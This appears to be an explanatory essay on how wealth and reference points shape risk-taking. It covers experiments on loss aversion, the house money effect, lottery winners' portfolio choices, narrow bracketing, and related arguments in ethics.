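Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wealth affects how people value gains and losses. They compared a person's attitude to money to a book in which each page shows the value curve at one level of assets, and they expected the curves to straighten as assets grow. They used a single curve as an approximation because most people, over a wide range of assets, value an even chance of 1,000 pounds or nothing at between 300 and 400 pounds. Log utility gives a value in that range only if the person's wealth is taken to be between 225 and 800 pounds, much less than the median family earned in a month.

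The reference point can also lag behind a change in wealth. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, a person has just lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now have 1,000 for certain or an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. If they have accepted the loss, they see a choice between gains and tend to take the 1,000. If they still measure from their earlier wealth, they see a choice between a certain loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing, and they tend to gamble. A fall in wealth can therefore make a person more willing to gamble, whereas log utility predicts that it makes them less willing.

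### A test with 77 students

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested whether loss aversion explains why people refuse the $11 bet. They ran the experiment in euros with 77 students in Rotterdam. Each student received a €10 fee, which covered any loss. In each of the four sessions, two randomly chosen students could play out one of their choices for money.

Uneven weighting of probabilities can also produce the refusal, so Bleichrodt and colleagues measured the chance of winning at which each student would give the gain and the loss equal weight. They used two methods, one that treats every outcome as an amount of final wealth and one that lets people weight the probabilities of gains and losses differently, as prospect theory does.

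| Offer | Average chance of winning | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Win €11 or lose €10 | 50% | 88% |
| The same, with odds adjusted for final wealth | 63% | 74% |
| The same, with odds adjusted separately for gains and losses | 52% | 87% |
| €11 paid into the bank first, then win €11 or lose €10 | 52% | 78% |
| €1 paid into the bank first, then €21 or nothing, against a certain €10 | 52% | 62% |

At a 63% chance of winning, the bet is worth about €3.20 on average, but three quarters of the students turned it down. The separate adjustment for gains and losses barely changed the odds or the refusal rate.

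In both of the last two offers, the student ends with €22 or €1 after gambling, or €11 after refusing, in addition to the fee and whatever else they own. Refusals fell by 16 points when the student could no longer see the worse outcome as a loss, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Mentioning a loss made people more cautious here, but bolder in Kahneman and Tversky's question. Prospect theory predicts both results, because Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between two losses, while the Rotterdam gamble combined a loss with a gain.

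When choices barely change with wealth, as in the Danish study, people may be judging gains and losses, or they may have something close to CARA utility over final wealth. These explanations are hard to distinguish using data on wealth, but the comparison separates them because CARA utility over final wealth predicts the same answer to the last two offers.

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. That is too strong, since 62% of people in their own experiment still refused when no outcome was a loss. They suggest that people underweight the chance of the larger gain, and that some students may have treated the certain €10 as their reference point. The wording of the offers also made a difference. The first three asked for a yes or a no, a format they chose because earlier evidence suggested that it brings out the most loss aversion. The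 last two asked for a choice between two options, and fewer people refused these, even in the version with a visible loss.

For each student, they estimated the loss weight by finding a certain gain and a certain loss that cancelled each other out. The median ratio of the gain to the loss was 2.25 and the mean was 2.71.

They also found that utility was linear over prizes from €25 to about €156, so curvature did not contribute to the refusals. To measure utility, they looked for a series of prizes separated by equal steps of utility. The average steps stayed between €31 and €35, whereas under log utility they would have grown. But the *Online Appendix to "Resolving Rabin's Paradox"* (2019) shows that each search began €32 above the previous prize and could move up or down by the same amount, so students who answered at random would also have produced steps averaging about €32. Linear utility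 is plausible for such small sums, but this measurement is weak evidence for it.

Most of the students were studying finance, and nobody could lose more than the €10 they had just received. These stakes were too small to show whether the same people would accept a large, favourable bet. In *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*, Lipman and Attema (2019) asked 201 business students about small and large gambles over hypothetical hours of life instead of money. Between 54% and 61% refused an even chance to gain 11 hours or lose 10, depending on the scenario, while between 79% and 91% accepted an even chance to gain 10,000 hours or lose 100. A loss weight of 2 explains both refusing the small gamble and accepting the large one. About 13% rejected both gambles. Loss aversion alone could explain this only with a loss weight above 100, and Lipman and Attema suspect that some of these students preferred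 not to gamble with their health.

### Money won earlier

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson reported experiments with real money in which people took more risk after a gain. They called this the house money effect, after gamblers who feel they are betting the casino's money. After a loss, people were especially attracted to gambles that offered a chance to break even.

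Log utility also predicts more risk-taking after a gain, but only because the person is richer, and winning $15 hardly changes the wealth of someone who owns $10,000. *Closing a Mental Account* explains that prospect theory can predict the opposite, because a person who still counts from the level before the win is on the part of the curve where extra gains matter less. According to *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, Thaler and Johnson proposed that people who are ahead see a later loss as a reduction in their gain until they have used up their winnings.

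Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, found the effect in hypothetical choices but doubted this explanation. They asked 380 male students at a Chinese military medical university about an even chance to win or lose 100 yuan. Of those who imagined having just won 100 yuan in the same game, 51.6% would bet again, compared with 33.7% of those who imagined having 100 yuan of allowance money. A person with log utility would reject this bet at any level of wealth.

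In a follow-up, 40 men imagined winning 100 yuan and then losing it. Of these, 87.5% said they would be unhappy, and 80% described the result as losing the 100 yuan they had won, not as a gain that had shrunk to zero. This suggests that their reference point had already risen to include the winnings. Peng and colleagues think people put winnings in a separate mental account, where a loss hurts less than losing ordinary income.

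Money handed out as a fee and money won from a bet may also have different effects. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separates the two and finds that handed-out money clearly increases risk-taking, while earlier winnings do so much less consistently. So when an experiment gives participants cash to make them richer, the cash may change their choices by feeling like a windfall as well as by adding to their wealth.

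Evidence from people who choose to gamble is closer to Thaler and Johnson's result. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking* reports that horse race bettors made riskier bets after gains and mostly spent what they had won. After losses they became more cautious, and wanting to break even did not necessarily lead them to bet more riskily. Other studies find more caution after gains and more risk-taking after losses.

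### A separate budget for gambling

If people keep their winnings separate from their other money, they may also keep a separate budget for gambling. *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries and expected utility theory* (Lewandowski, 2014) keeps expected utility but replaces total wealth with gambling wealth, the part a person sets aside for gambles. The idea comes from Foster and Hart. Under log utility, for example, a person with gambling wealth below $2,100 refuses an even chance to win $105 or lose $100, however much other money they have.

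Lewandowski mainly studies the gap between the most a person would pay for a lottery ticket and the least they would sell it for. He cites a survey by Horowitz and McConnell, which found that selling prices for lotteries averaged 2.1 times buying prices. Under log utility, as with Bernoulli's ticket, the gap is wide only at low wealth, so a small gambling budget can produce a wide gap. The table gives the two prices for an even chance of €100 or nothing.

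| Gambling budget | Buying price | Selling price | Selling price ÷ buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | €12.80 | €26.53 | 2.07 |
| €44 | €27.40 | €35.60 | 1.30 |
| €100 | €38.20 | €41.42 | 1.08 |
| €1,000 | €48.75 | €48.81 | 1.00 |

A budget of about €15 therefore reproduces the average gap. Lewandowski proposes testing the idea by giving participants more money to trade with, which should narrow the gap.

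Under loss aversion with a loss weight of 2 and no curvature, a person pays up to €33.33 for the ticket and asks at least €66.67 to sell it, at any level of wealth. This selling price is above the ticket's average value of €50. A risk-averse person who cares only about final wealth, or about a final gambling budget, never asks for more than the average value. Selling prices above it are therefore evidence for loss aversion rather than a small gambling budget.

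With a small budget, paying for a ticket can reverse which gamble a person prefers. Suppose a person with g = 2 and a budget of $60 is offered either an even chance of $100 or a 75% chance of $40. If the ticket is free, they take the chance of $100. But they would pay up to about $23.50 for the chance of $40 and only about $21.70 for the chance of $100, because paying leaves them with less money if the ticket wins nothing. Lewandowski shows that nobody can exploit this pattern to take money from the person without risk.

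Experiments more often find another reversal, in which people choose the safer ticket but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. A gambling budget cannot explain that, because under expected utility the ticket a person prefers also has the higher selling price. Lewandowski shows that loss aversion can explain it.

A gambling budget also does not explain Kahneman and Tversky's pair. If the bonus goes into the budget, the final budgets are the same in both questions. If it does not, a person with log utility still takes the certain option both times, because both gambles are fair. In the Rotterdam experiment, if the money paid into the bank stays outside the budget, a person with log utility gives different answers to the last two offers at even odds only if the budget is between €100 and €110. Few students are likely to have had a budget in that range.

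### How strong and how general is loss aversion?

The *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* by Brown and colleagues (2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. Its mean loss weight is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 1.82 and 2.10. The median of the raw estimates was 1.69, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024).

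With no curvature, a person with any weight above 1.1 refuses the $11 bet, so the exact average matters little there. It matters more for Samuelson's bet, an even chance to win $200 or lose $100. At every level of wealth, a person with a weight of 1.69 accepts that bet and a person with a weight of 2.25 refuses it.

The more serious dispute is whether small losses have extra weight at all. Kahneman and Tversky supported their claim that losses weigh more than gains with utility curves that earlier researchers had measured for 30 business decision-makers. Nearly all the curves were considerably steeper for losses. Eldad Yechiam argues in a 2019 review that the early studies found loss aversion for very large losses but often not for smaller ones. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite this review among the serious arguments against loss aversion. The refusals in Rotterdam are evidence of some loss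 aversion at €10, but the wording affected choices there, so the refusals could also reflect a plain reluctance to accept bets.

The direction of the effect may also depend on the reference point. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) describes experiments in which people rated how they would feel about results better or worse than they expected, such as an exam grade when they expected a B or a D. Depending on the expectation, people could be loss averse or could give gains more weight than equal losses. These were ratings of imagined feelings, so they do not show how the same people would bet.

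Loss aversion also seems to vary with age. Gupta and Mukherjee (2025), in *Age-Related Differences in Loss Aversion*, pooled five datasets covering 1,120 people aged 15 to 93 and found that it was lowest at about 51. Students, who supply much of the laboratory evidence, may therefore be more loss averse than the middle-aged people who make many of the largest financial decisions.

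## How investment risk changes after a gain in wealth

When households divide their savings between shares and safer assets such as bank deposits, they take much larger risks than most experiments offer. The risky share is the fraction of financial wealth they put into shares and other risky assets. Under CRRA utility, this fraction should stay the same as households grow richer, so economists test the theory by checking whether it does.

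### The share that CRRA utility predicts

If a person can buy and sell everything that counts as their wealth, the best risky share is approximately

risky share = e/(g·σ²),

where e is the average return on shares above the return on the safe asset, and σ² is the variance of that return. Frøseth (2026), in *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework*, derives the formula. Wealth drops out of it for the same reason that it drops out of any gamble on a fixed share of wealth. If shares earn 8 percentage points more than deposits on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, a person with g = 5 puts 40% of their wealth into shares, whether they own $10,000 or $10 million. For log utility the figure is 200%, so the person would borrow as much as they own to buy more shares.

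The risky share rises with wealth if relative risk aversion falls. Frøseth's example is a person who needs a minimum amount to live on. They set aside a sum H in the safe asset to pay for it and invest the rest as a CRRA investor would, which gives

risky share = e/(g·σ²) × (1 − H/w).

If the minimum, H, is $50,000 and the person would put 40% of wealth into shares under CRRA utility with no minimum, the person puts 20% into shares at a wealth of $100,000, 30% at $200,000 and 38% at $1 million. Economists often treat the minimum as a habit, meaning the standard of living a person is used to.

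Wealthier households hold a larger share of their portfolios in risky assets, but this may be because investors who took more risk became rich. Economists therefore turned to panel studies, which follow the same households over time.

### Panel studies that disagree

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2008), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, used about 20 years of a US household survey to relate changes in households' risky share to changes in their savings over two or five years. They included only households that owned shares or mutual funds at both the start and end of the period. In the data for 1984 to 1999, a household whose savings grew by 10% lowered its risky share from, say, 50% to 49.87%. In the habit model they tested, a household keeps a fixed sum in safe assets and puts everything else into shares, so a household with $50,000 in each would respond to a 10%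 gain by raising its risky share from 50% to 54.5%. The data were much closer to CRRA. Chiappori and Paiella (2008), in *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant*, reached the same conclusion from Italian panel data, in which the response of the risky share to wealth was small and statistically insignificant.

Studies of Swedish records instead found that risk-taking rises with wealth. Calvet, Campbell and Sodini (2009) found that individual investors whose portfolios had done well moved towards riskier assets. Calvet and Sodini compared twins in *Twin Picks* (2014) and found that the risky share increases with financial wealth, though more slowly as wealth grows. They take this as strong support for relative risk aversion that falls with wealth.

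*Risk Aversion and Wealth*, by Paravisini, Rappoport and Ravina, estimates risk aversion from each investment that people made on a website for lending to other individuals. Relative risk aversion, measured against income from the loans, averaged 2.85 and had a median of 1.62. Investors became more cautious after their housing wealth fell, which also suggests that relative risk aversion falls as people get richer. The estimates fit poorly with the idea that investors consider all their wealth when choosing loans, since someone with log utility, $200,000 in wealth and $100 in expected income from the loans would have a coefficient of 0.0005 on this measure.

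### The same gain by different routes

Much of the disagreement comes from how the extra wealth arrives. Suppose a household has $50,000 in shares and $50,000 in the bank, and its savings grow by 10%.

| What happens | Shares | Bank | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares gain 20% and the household does nothing | $60,000 | $50,000 | 54.5% |
| A $10,000 inheritance arrives and the household does nothing | $50,000 | $60,000 | 45.5% |
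| Either happens and the household restores its old share | $55,000 | $55,000 | 50.0% |

The first row matches the habit model's prediction, even though the household has made no decision. The second row looks like rising relative risk aversion. If people are slow to rebalance, studies that use investment gains will therefore tend to find that the risky share rises, while studies that use income or inheritances will tend to find that it falls.

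People are very slow to rebalance. Brunnermeier and Nagel calculated how each household's risky share, the fraction of its wealth in risky assets, would have changed if the household had not bought or sold any stock. For each point of that change, the actual risky share moved by about 0.75 points. Some households probably forgot to report trades, which makes them look more passive than they were, but the figure was still about 0.65 among those that reported a trade. When Brunnermeier and Nagel allowed for a delayed response, 10% more wealth later raised a risky share of 50% to at most 50.4%.

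Errors in survey answers produce similar false patterns. A household that overstates its bank balance appears richer and more cautious, and one that overstates its shares appears richer and bolder. Brunnermeier and Nagel addressed this by using income growth and inheritances as instruments for the change in wealth. Their estimates remained slightly negative but became much less precise. Calvet, Campbell and Sodini used the return each portfolio would have earned without trading as their instrument, which corresponds to the first row of the table. Their statistical model allows for slow rebalancing, but Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, in *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, think the result of Calvet, Campbell and Sodini probably still reflects slow rebalancing.

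Comparing twins has a separate weakness. Twins share much of their upbringing, and identical twins share their genes, but something must have made one of them richer. If the richer twin is more patient or more interested in finance, that trait may also explain the twin's larger risky share.

### Lottery winners in Sweden

A lottery avoids these problems because chance decides who becomes richer. Briggs and colleagues linked official records of everyone's savings to three Swedish lotteries: a monthly subscription lottery, a scratch-card lottery whose luckiest buyers drew a prize on television, and a lottery for holders of special savings accounts. The sample covers 49,955 players who already owned shares or mutual funds before draws held between 2000 and 2007. Briggs and colleagues compared players only with others who had the same chance of winning a given prize. For example, they matched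 each big winner of the subscription lottery with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets.

A prize of $100,000 lowered the risky share by 4.8 percentage points by the end of the year, from an average of about 42%. The share was still 3.2 to 4.3 points lower in each of the next four years. These figures are averages across prizes of different sizes. Prizes of $10,000 to $100,000 had no clear effect, while prizes of $100,000 to $250,000 cut the risky share by 18 points and larger prizes cut it by 17 points.

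A fall in investment risk after a win seems to be a deliberate choice rather than the result of winners being slow to move the prize out of the bank account it arrives in. At the end of the year of the win, only $24 of every $100 won was still in the bank, and in later years only $8 to $12 was. Winners had moved much of the money into bonds and low-risk interest funds.

Briggs and colleagues also applied Brunnermeier and Nagel's method to the Swedish players, using only the years before they won. Most estimates were close to zero or too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and three of the four were statistically indistinguishable from the American ones. So the same people seem to behave as CRRA predicts when a researcher studies ordinary changes in their wealth, but to invest more cautiously after winning a lottery. The disagreement therefore more likely comes from the method than from any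 difference between Swedes and Americans.

### Future earnings as part of wealth

The Swedish result may not contradict CRRA, because the formula for the risky share assumes that people can trade all their wealth, and nobody can sell their future wages. With the returns assumed above, the formula gives a rise in g from about 4.8 to 5.4 when the risky share falls from 41.8% to 37%.

Briggs and colleagues use a model in which a person with CRRA utility has savings W and future earnings worth F. The person cannot borrow against the earnings, which are fairly safe and unrelated to the stock market. The best risky share of savings is then approximately

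risky share = (1 + F/W) × e/(g·σ²).

Secure future earnings work like a large holding of safe bonds, so a person who has them can put more of their savings into shares. A windfall makes these earnings a smaller part of the person's total wealth. A person might, for example, want 20% of their total wealth in shares at every level of wealth.

| Situation | Savings | Future earnings | Amount in shares | Share of savings |
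|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | $100,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | 60% |
| Wins $100,000 at once | $200,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 | 40% |
| Wins instalments worth $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $80,000 | 80% |

The lump-sum winner buys another $20,000 of stock, yet the risky share falls by 20 percentage points. Relative risk aversion over total wealth has not changed. A second prize of $100,000 would lower the share by less, to 33%.

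The last row gives a sharper test, because the risky share would not rise if wealth only made people more cautious. Some scratch-card players won a lump sum and others won monthly payments of $1,500 to $8,000 for 10 to 25 years, depending on the symbols on their ticket. Briggs and colleagues compared 1,065 lump-sum winners with 227 instalment winners. For each $100,000 won, the risky share fell by 2.3 percentage points in the first year among lump-sum winners and rose by 0.3 among instalment winners. A year later the changes were −1.3 and +1.7. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The two groups then became harder to tell apart, and by the fourth year both groups' shares had fallen by similar amounts.

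The direction of the effect fits the model, but its size fits less well. The instalment winners' risky share rose by less than two percentage points, compared with 20 in the example. Some winners may not have adjusted their investments, or may not have thought of the payments as similar to a bond.

Other comparisons point the same way but are not conclusive. The fall was 5.5 points among players with high expected earnings relative to their savings and 3.5 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 5.8 points among people who were not self-employed and only 1.6 among the self-employed, whose income is less like a safe bond. But people were not randomly assigned to self-employment, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

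### Earnings and habits together

After a windfall, earnings lower the risky share and habits raise it. To see which effect is stronger, Briggs and colleagues simulated the lifetimes of Swedish households with g = 5, realistic wages and pensions, and lottery prizes like the real ones. With earnings alone, a $100,000 prize lowered the simulated risky share by 10.9 percentage points, more than twice the observed fall. Adding a compulsory minimum level of spending, equal to half the previous year's average household income, reduced the fall to 5.2 points, close to the 4.8 in the data.

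The version with habits also correctly predicts that prizes below $100,000 make little difference, but it is less accurate about who reacts most. In the simulation, players with low expected earnings relative to savings reduced their risky share more than the others, while the records show the opposite. The close match for the average is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially because the required spending level is a rough assumption.

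Minimum spending makes relative risk aversion fall as wealth rises, as in Frøseth's formula. The Swedish data therefore best fit a model in which it falls, although they seem at first to show that it rises.

*Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences* (Meeuwis, 2020) tests, without a lottery, whether relative risk aversion changes with wealth. In a model with future earnings and CRRA utility, a rise in pay increases the risky share because future earnings grow, and a good return on investments reduces it because savings grow. The effects of a 10% pay rise and a 10% return should cancel. If their sum is positive, relative risk aversion must fall as total wealth rises. In this model, Brunnermeier and Nagel's instrument also has a problem, because a pay rise affects the risky share through future earnings as well as savings.

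Meeuwis studied the retirement accounts and incomes of millions of Americans from 2006 to 2018. A lasting 10% rise in income increased the share in equities by about 0.4%, and by 1.8% among people who made substantial changes to their portfolios that year. After allowing for slow rebalancing, returns lowered the equity share slightly. The combined effect of income and returns was positive. In Meeuwis's life-cycle model, it implies that risk aversion falls by 1.7% when income rises permanently by 10%, so a person with g = 5 would move to about 4.9. Choices in the mobile game departed from CRRA in the same direction and by a similarly modest amount.

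### Buying shares for the first time

The risky share usually changes gradually with wealth, so it has no break-even wealth. Entering the stock market is a yes-or-no choice, more like accepting a gamble, and it can have one. Suppose owning stocks requires fees and attention worth a fixed $160 a year. For a person with g = 5 and the returns assumed earlier, being able to invest in stocks is worth e²/(2g·σ²) of wealth, or about 1.6% a year. This person stays out of the market below a wealth of about $10,000 and invests above it. This happens under CRRA utility even though the risky share of those who invest doesn't depend on wealth.

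Gains in wealth bring some people into the stock market. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that a 10% rise in savings increased the chance of entering by about one percentage point. *Windfall gains and stock market participation*, a 2021 study by four of the same economists, found that a $150,000 Swedish lottery prize raised ownership among people without shares by 12 percentage points. But most of these winners stayed out. The study's model predicted far more new investors, even with an entry cost of $31,000. Pessimistic beliefs about returns were a major reason for the gap. A risk-averse person who expects shares to earn no more than deposits will not buy them at any level of wealth.

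*Wealth Shocks and Portfolio Choice* (Christelis, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar question in a wider population. In June 2021, a European Central Bank survey asked about 10,000 people in the six largest euro-area countries to imagine winning a lottery. The survey chose the prize at random from €5,000, €10,000, €20,000, €30,000 and €50,000. People said how much they would spend, save or use to repay debt over the next 12 months, and then divided the savings among bank accounts, shares, mutual funds, bonds and pensions.

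Christelis and colleagues report that the largest prize raised the proportion of people who would invest in risky assets by 8.4 to 12.8 percentage points, but most would still not invest. Among those who would, the share that went into risky assets was the same for prizes up to €20,000 and rose by at most 2% for larger ones. They conclude that most investors have constant relative risk aversion.

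This can be consistent with the fall among Swedish winners, because the survey asked only how people would divide the new money. In the example with future earnings, the CRRA investor puts 20% of every additional dollar into shares. The risky share of the prize is then constant, while the risky share of all savings falls.

Two other features of the survey limit the conclusion. Larger prizes attract people who would not have invested a smaller one, so the investors at €50,000 differ somewhat from those at €5,000. If the newcomers are more cautious, they may hide an increase among the others. The prizes were also imaginary, and people who say they would buy shares may leave real winnings in the bank.

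### From portfolios to single gambles

Choices between fixed gambles can flip as wealth rises even if the fraction of wealth in stocks stays constant or falls. These flips depend on absolute risk aversion, A, which is better judged by the amount of money in stocks. Under the same approximation as before, the best amount is e/(A·σ²), so it grows with wealth exactly when A falls. Under CARA utility, A is constant, so a person would put none of a windfall into stocks.

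Swedish players held about $8 more in shares and equity funds at the end of the year for every $100 they won, and $11 to $14 more in each of the next three years. The estimate for the fourth year, about $3, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Overall, the winners behaved like people whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, even though the percentage of their savings in shares went down.

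Portfolios are much less informative about which small gambles people will accept. With the returns assumed above, an average risky share of 41% implies a g of about 5 if people ignore future earnings, and about 15 if they count future earnings worth twice their savings. For an even chance to win $110 or lose $100, the break-even wealth is then roughly $5,500 and $16,000, respectively. Many people who own more than that refuse such bets, perhaps because they consider their savings and earnings only when they invest.

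These data also cannot show whether a preference flips twice. The studies mostly consider a choice between a risky asset and a safe one, where Pratt's result allows only one flip. Testing for a second flip would require the same person to choose between two risky options, such as X and Y, at several levels of wealth.

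## Whether preferences between gambles should depend on wealth

Under log utility, an even chance to win $110 or lose $100 is a bad bet for a person with $1,000 and a good one for a person with $1,200. A critic may find this odd, arguing that a bet consists of prizes and odds, which are the same for everyone, so a good bet should be good for anyone.

The usual reply is that people live on what they have after the bet, and the same loss leaves people with different wealth in different positions. Losing $100 may leave someone who had $150 unable to buy food next week, while someone who had $150,000 will hardly notice.

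Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reports a general consensus that appeals to the long run fail to show that everyone should take bets with a positive average payoff. These arguments rely on a theorem about an endless series of independent gambles, but real people face only finitely many. The axioms of expected utility don't support the critic either, because they allow a person to maximise the average of any rising function of money, however sharply it bends.

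For small stakes, though, the critic is nearly right. Bleichrodt and colleagues draw the practical lesson from Rabin's theorem that people should be close to risk neutral when little is at stake. Log utility implies the same for most people. To a person with $50,000, the $110 bet is worth $4.89, only 11 cents less than its average gain.

### Can a trader profit from the flips?

A person whose choices change with wealth might seem easy to exploit through a series of deals that they want individually but that together leave them poorer whatever happens.

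Someone who ranks final wealth by expected utility and counts every gamble they already hold will never accept a series of deals that leaves them poorer in every case. Each deal they accept raises their expected utility, so the whole series does too, whereas ending up poorer in every case would lower it.

Bernoulli's ticket illustrates this near the wealth at which the choice flips. A man with log utility and 49,600 ducats buys the ticket for 9,000, because his wealth is just above the 49,500 at which he would be indifferent. He now has 40,600 ducats and the ticket, and he would sell it back for 9,000 only if he had less than 40,500. If he then lost 5,000 ducats elsewhere, he would sell the ticket for 8,990, which is less than he paid, but the trader could not have counted on that loss.

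People who judge outcomes from a reference point are easier to exploit. Suppose the person described earlier, whose value for a gain of x is x^0.9 and who gives losses double weight, is due to receive 1,500 pounds. A trader persuades them to think of this as 500 less than the 2,000 they might have had, and offers to replace it with an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, for a fee of 20. They accept because they now see only losses, and so prefer to gamble. Before the gamble takes place, the trader points out that they are sure of at least 980 and offers a certain 1,460 instead. They accept again because they now see only gains, and so prefer certainty. They end up with 40 pounds less than they were due at the start.

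The trick works only if the trader can move the reference point twice and the person does not compare the first position with the last. Someone who always measures gains and losses from what they currently own is harder to exploit this way, because loss aversion makes most swaps unattractive, but they can still choose badly when no trader is involved.

### Judging one gamble at a time

The advice to maximize expected utility of final wealth is hard to follow exactly, because a person must know everything they own and every other risk they face, and judge each new gamble together with all of these. Most people look at one gamble at a time, which economists call narrow bracketing.

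Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that unless a person has CARA preferences, there is some pair of independent choices, each between two options, where judging them separately leads the person to a combination that another combination stochastically dominates.

Their theorem generalises an example that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A person makes two choices:

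- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Many people take the sure gain in the first choice and gamble in the second. The opposite choices would leave them $10 better off in every case.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and gamble on the loss | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain and sure loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

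The second gamble is the first one with $1,000 taken off both outcomes. A person who takes the sure $240 gives up the first gamble for that amount. If the same person refuses the sure loss of $750, they give up $250 to have the same gamble from a starting point $1,000 lower. In effect, they have sold the gamble for $240 and bought it back for $250.

Under CARA utility, subtracting $1,000 from both outcomes of a gamble lowers its value by exactly $1,000, so the two prices are always equal. Under any other utility function, some gamble has two different prices, and a pair of sure amounts between them creates the trap.

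A person with log utility can still end up with a worse pair of gambles if they judge each choice separately. For a person with $2,000, a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 is worth $213. If both outcomes are lowered by $1,000, the gamble becomes a 75% chance of losing $1,000, which is as bad as a sure loss of $811. Suppose this person can choose between the first gamble and a sure gain of $210, and also between the second gamble and a sure loss of $808. Judging each choice separately, they take the first gamble and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $192 and a 75% chance of losing $808. The sure gain and the second gamble would have given a 25% chance of gaining $210 and a 75% chance of losing $790, which is $18 better in both cases. If they had considered the two choices together, log utility would have led them to the better pair.

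The possible cost of narrow bracketing depends on the person's preferences. With this gamble, it is at most $24 for a person with log utility and $2,000. If they have $100,000, it is about one cent, because their utility curve is almost straight over the range of the gamble. For the person with the power 0.9 and double weight on losses, who counts gains and losses rather than total wealth, it is about $59 at every level of wealth.

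In a laboratory experiment with real money, 28% of Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants chose a dominated combination. The share was higher in a survey with large hypothetical stakes, and personal characteristics made little difference. An earlier version of the paper estimates that about 83% of people bracket narrowly. It also reports that when the experimenters tested the cause by showing the two choices as a single choice among combinations, dominated choices disappeared in the laboratory and became much rarer in the survey.

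*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) also studies how people group their choices. According to *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, a 2020 version covered three settings. The choices of 40% to 44% of participants fitted narrow bracketing, while at most 15% behaved as if they considered all their choices together.

These results show that people don't follow the advice, but they don't show that people should replace it. A person can often follow it with only a rough idea of their wealth. Someone who knows they own between $50,000 and $500,000 is far above the log break-even wealth of $8,798 for the $240 choice, so they can take every independent gamble of that size that has a higher average payoff than the alternative.

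Not knowing one's wealth can even make the decision easier. Tarsney gives the example of a young person choosing a fund for her retirement savings who cares only about her total wealth when she retires. She does not know what her other assets will be worth by then. If that uncertainty is wide enough, has thick enough tails and is independent of the fund, the fund with the higher average payoff also gives her a better chance of reaching any given total. Everyone who prefers more money to less should then choose that fund. Mu and colleagues found the same effect for small bets.

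### Adding a sure sum to every prize

CARA utility avoids this difficulty because a person can value independent gambles separately, ignoring their wealth and other independent risks, without ever choosing a dominated combination. The most they would pay for a ticket also equals the least they would sell it for.

In 1959, the mathematician Johann Pfanzagl proposed a consistency axiom that also implies that preferences between gambles should not depend on wealth. According to the axiom, adding a sure sum to every outcome of a gamble should raise the gamble's value by exactly that sum. For example, a ticket that pays $1,000 or $1,100 should be worth $1,000 more than a ticket that pays nothing or $100.

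Only linear and exponential utility satisfy the axiom that adding the same sure sum to every outcome should not change preferences between gambles. Adding the sum to every outcome has the same effect as adding it to initial wealth, so the axiom requires each gamble's risk premium to be the same at every level of wealth.

Log utility violates the axiom. To a person with $50, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $36.60. With $1,000 added to both outcomes, it is worth $1,048.86, an increase of about $1,012. The extra $12 arises because the sure money makes the risk easier to bear. Anyone who thinks savings should have this effect has a reason to reject the axiom, so the axiom alone cannot settle the dispute.

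Accepting the axiom commits people who are cautious about small bets to extreme caution about larger ones. A person with CARA utility who is indifferent to the $110 bet (c of about 0.00091) refuses any even-odds bet with a possible loss of about $763 or more, however large the prize. This limit is the same for a person with $5,000 and a person with $5 billion.

A smaller coefficient still produces absurd choices. With c = 0.00001, a billionaire turns down an even chance to lose $70,000 or win any amount, however large. A person with the same coefficient whose entire wealth is $1,000 would stake all of it on a coin toss to win $1,011. No single coefficient gives reasonable choices for both people.

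One could set the coefficient c according to wealth w, at 1/w for someone with log utility, and use it for every gamble that is small compared with w. A person with $100,000 would then use c = 0.00001 and seldom choose wrongly on bets of a few thousand dollars. This shortcut is sensible, but the person has to reset c after a large gain or loss, and so gives up Pfanzagl's axiom.

### Lives that a choice cannot affect

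Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about the number of people helped. Suppose a charity can save 240 people for certain or take a 25% chance of saving 1,000. If the value of an outcome is the logarithm of the total number of good lives there have ever been, the charity should save the 240 if there have been fewer than 8,798 good lives, not counting the people at stake, and take the chance if there have been more. The right choice then depends on people the charity cannot affect, including people who died thousands of years ago.

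Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes this point with an updated version of the Egyptology objection. Jefferson McMahan and Derek Parfit made the original objection in the 1980s against judging the world by people's average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems irrelevant. Under Wilkinson's principle of Background Independence, adding the same amount of value to every outcome of two lotteries never changes their ranking. A concave function of total value generally violates this principle, just as log utility violates Pfanzagl's axiom.

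The effect is tiny for ordinary choices. Tarsney cites an estimate of roughly 100 billion humans born so far, so a logarithm of the total is nearly linear over a difference of 1,000 lives. The background population matters only when the stakes are of comparable size, as in choices that affect whether humanity survives.

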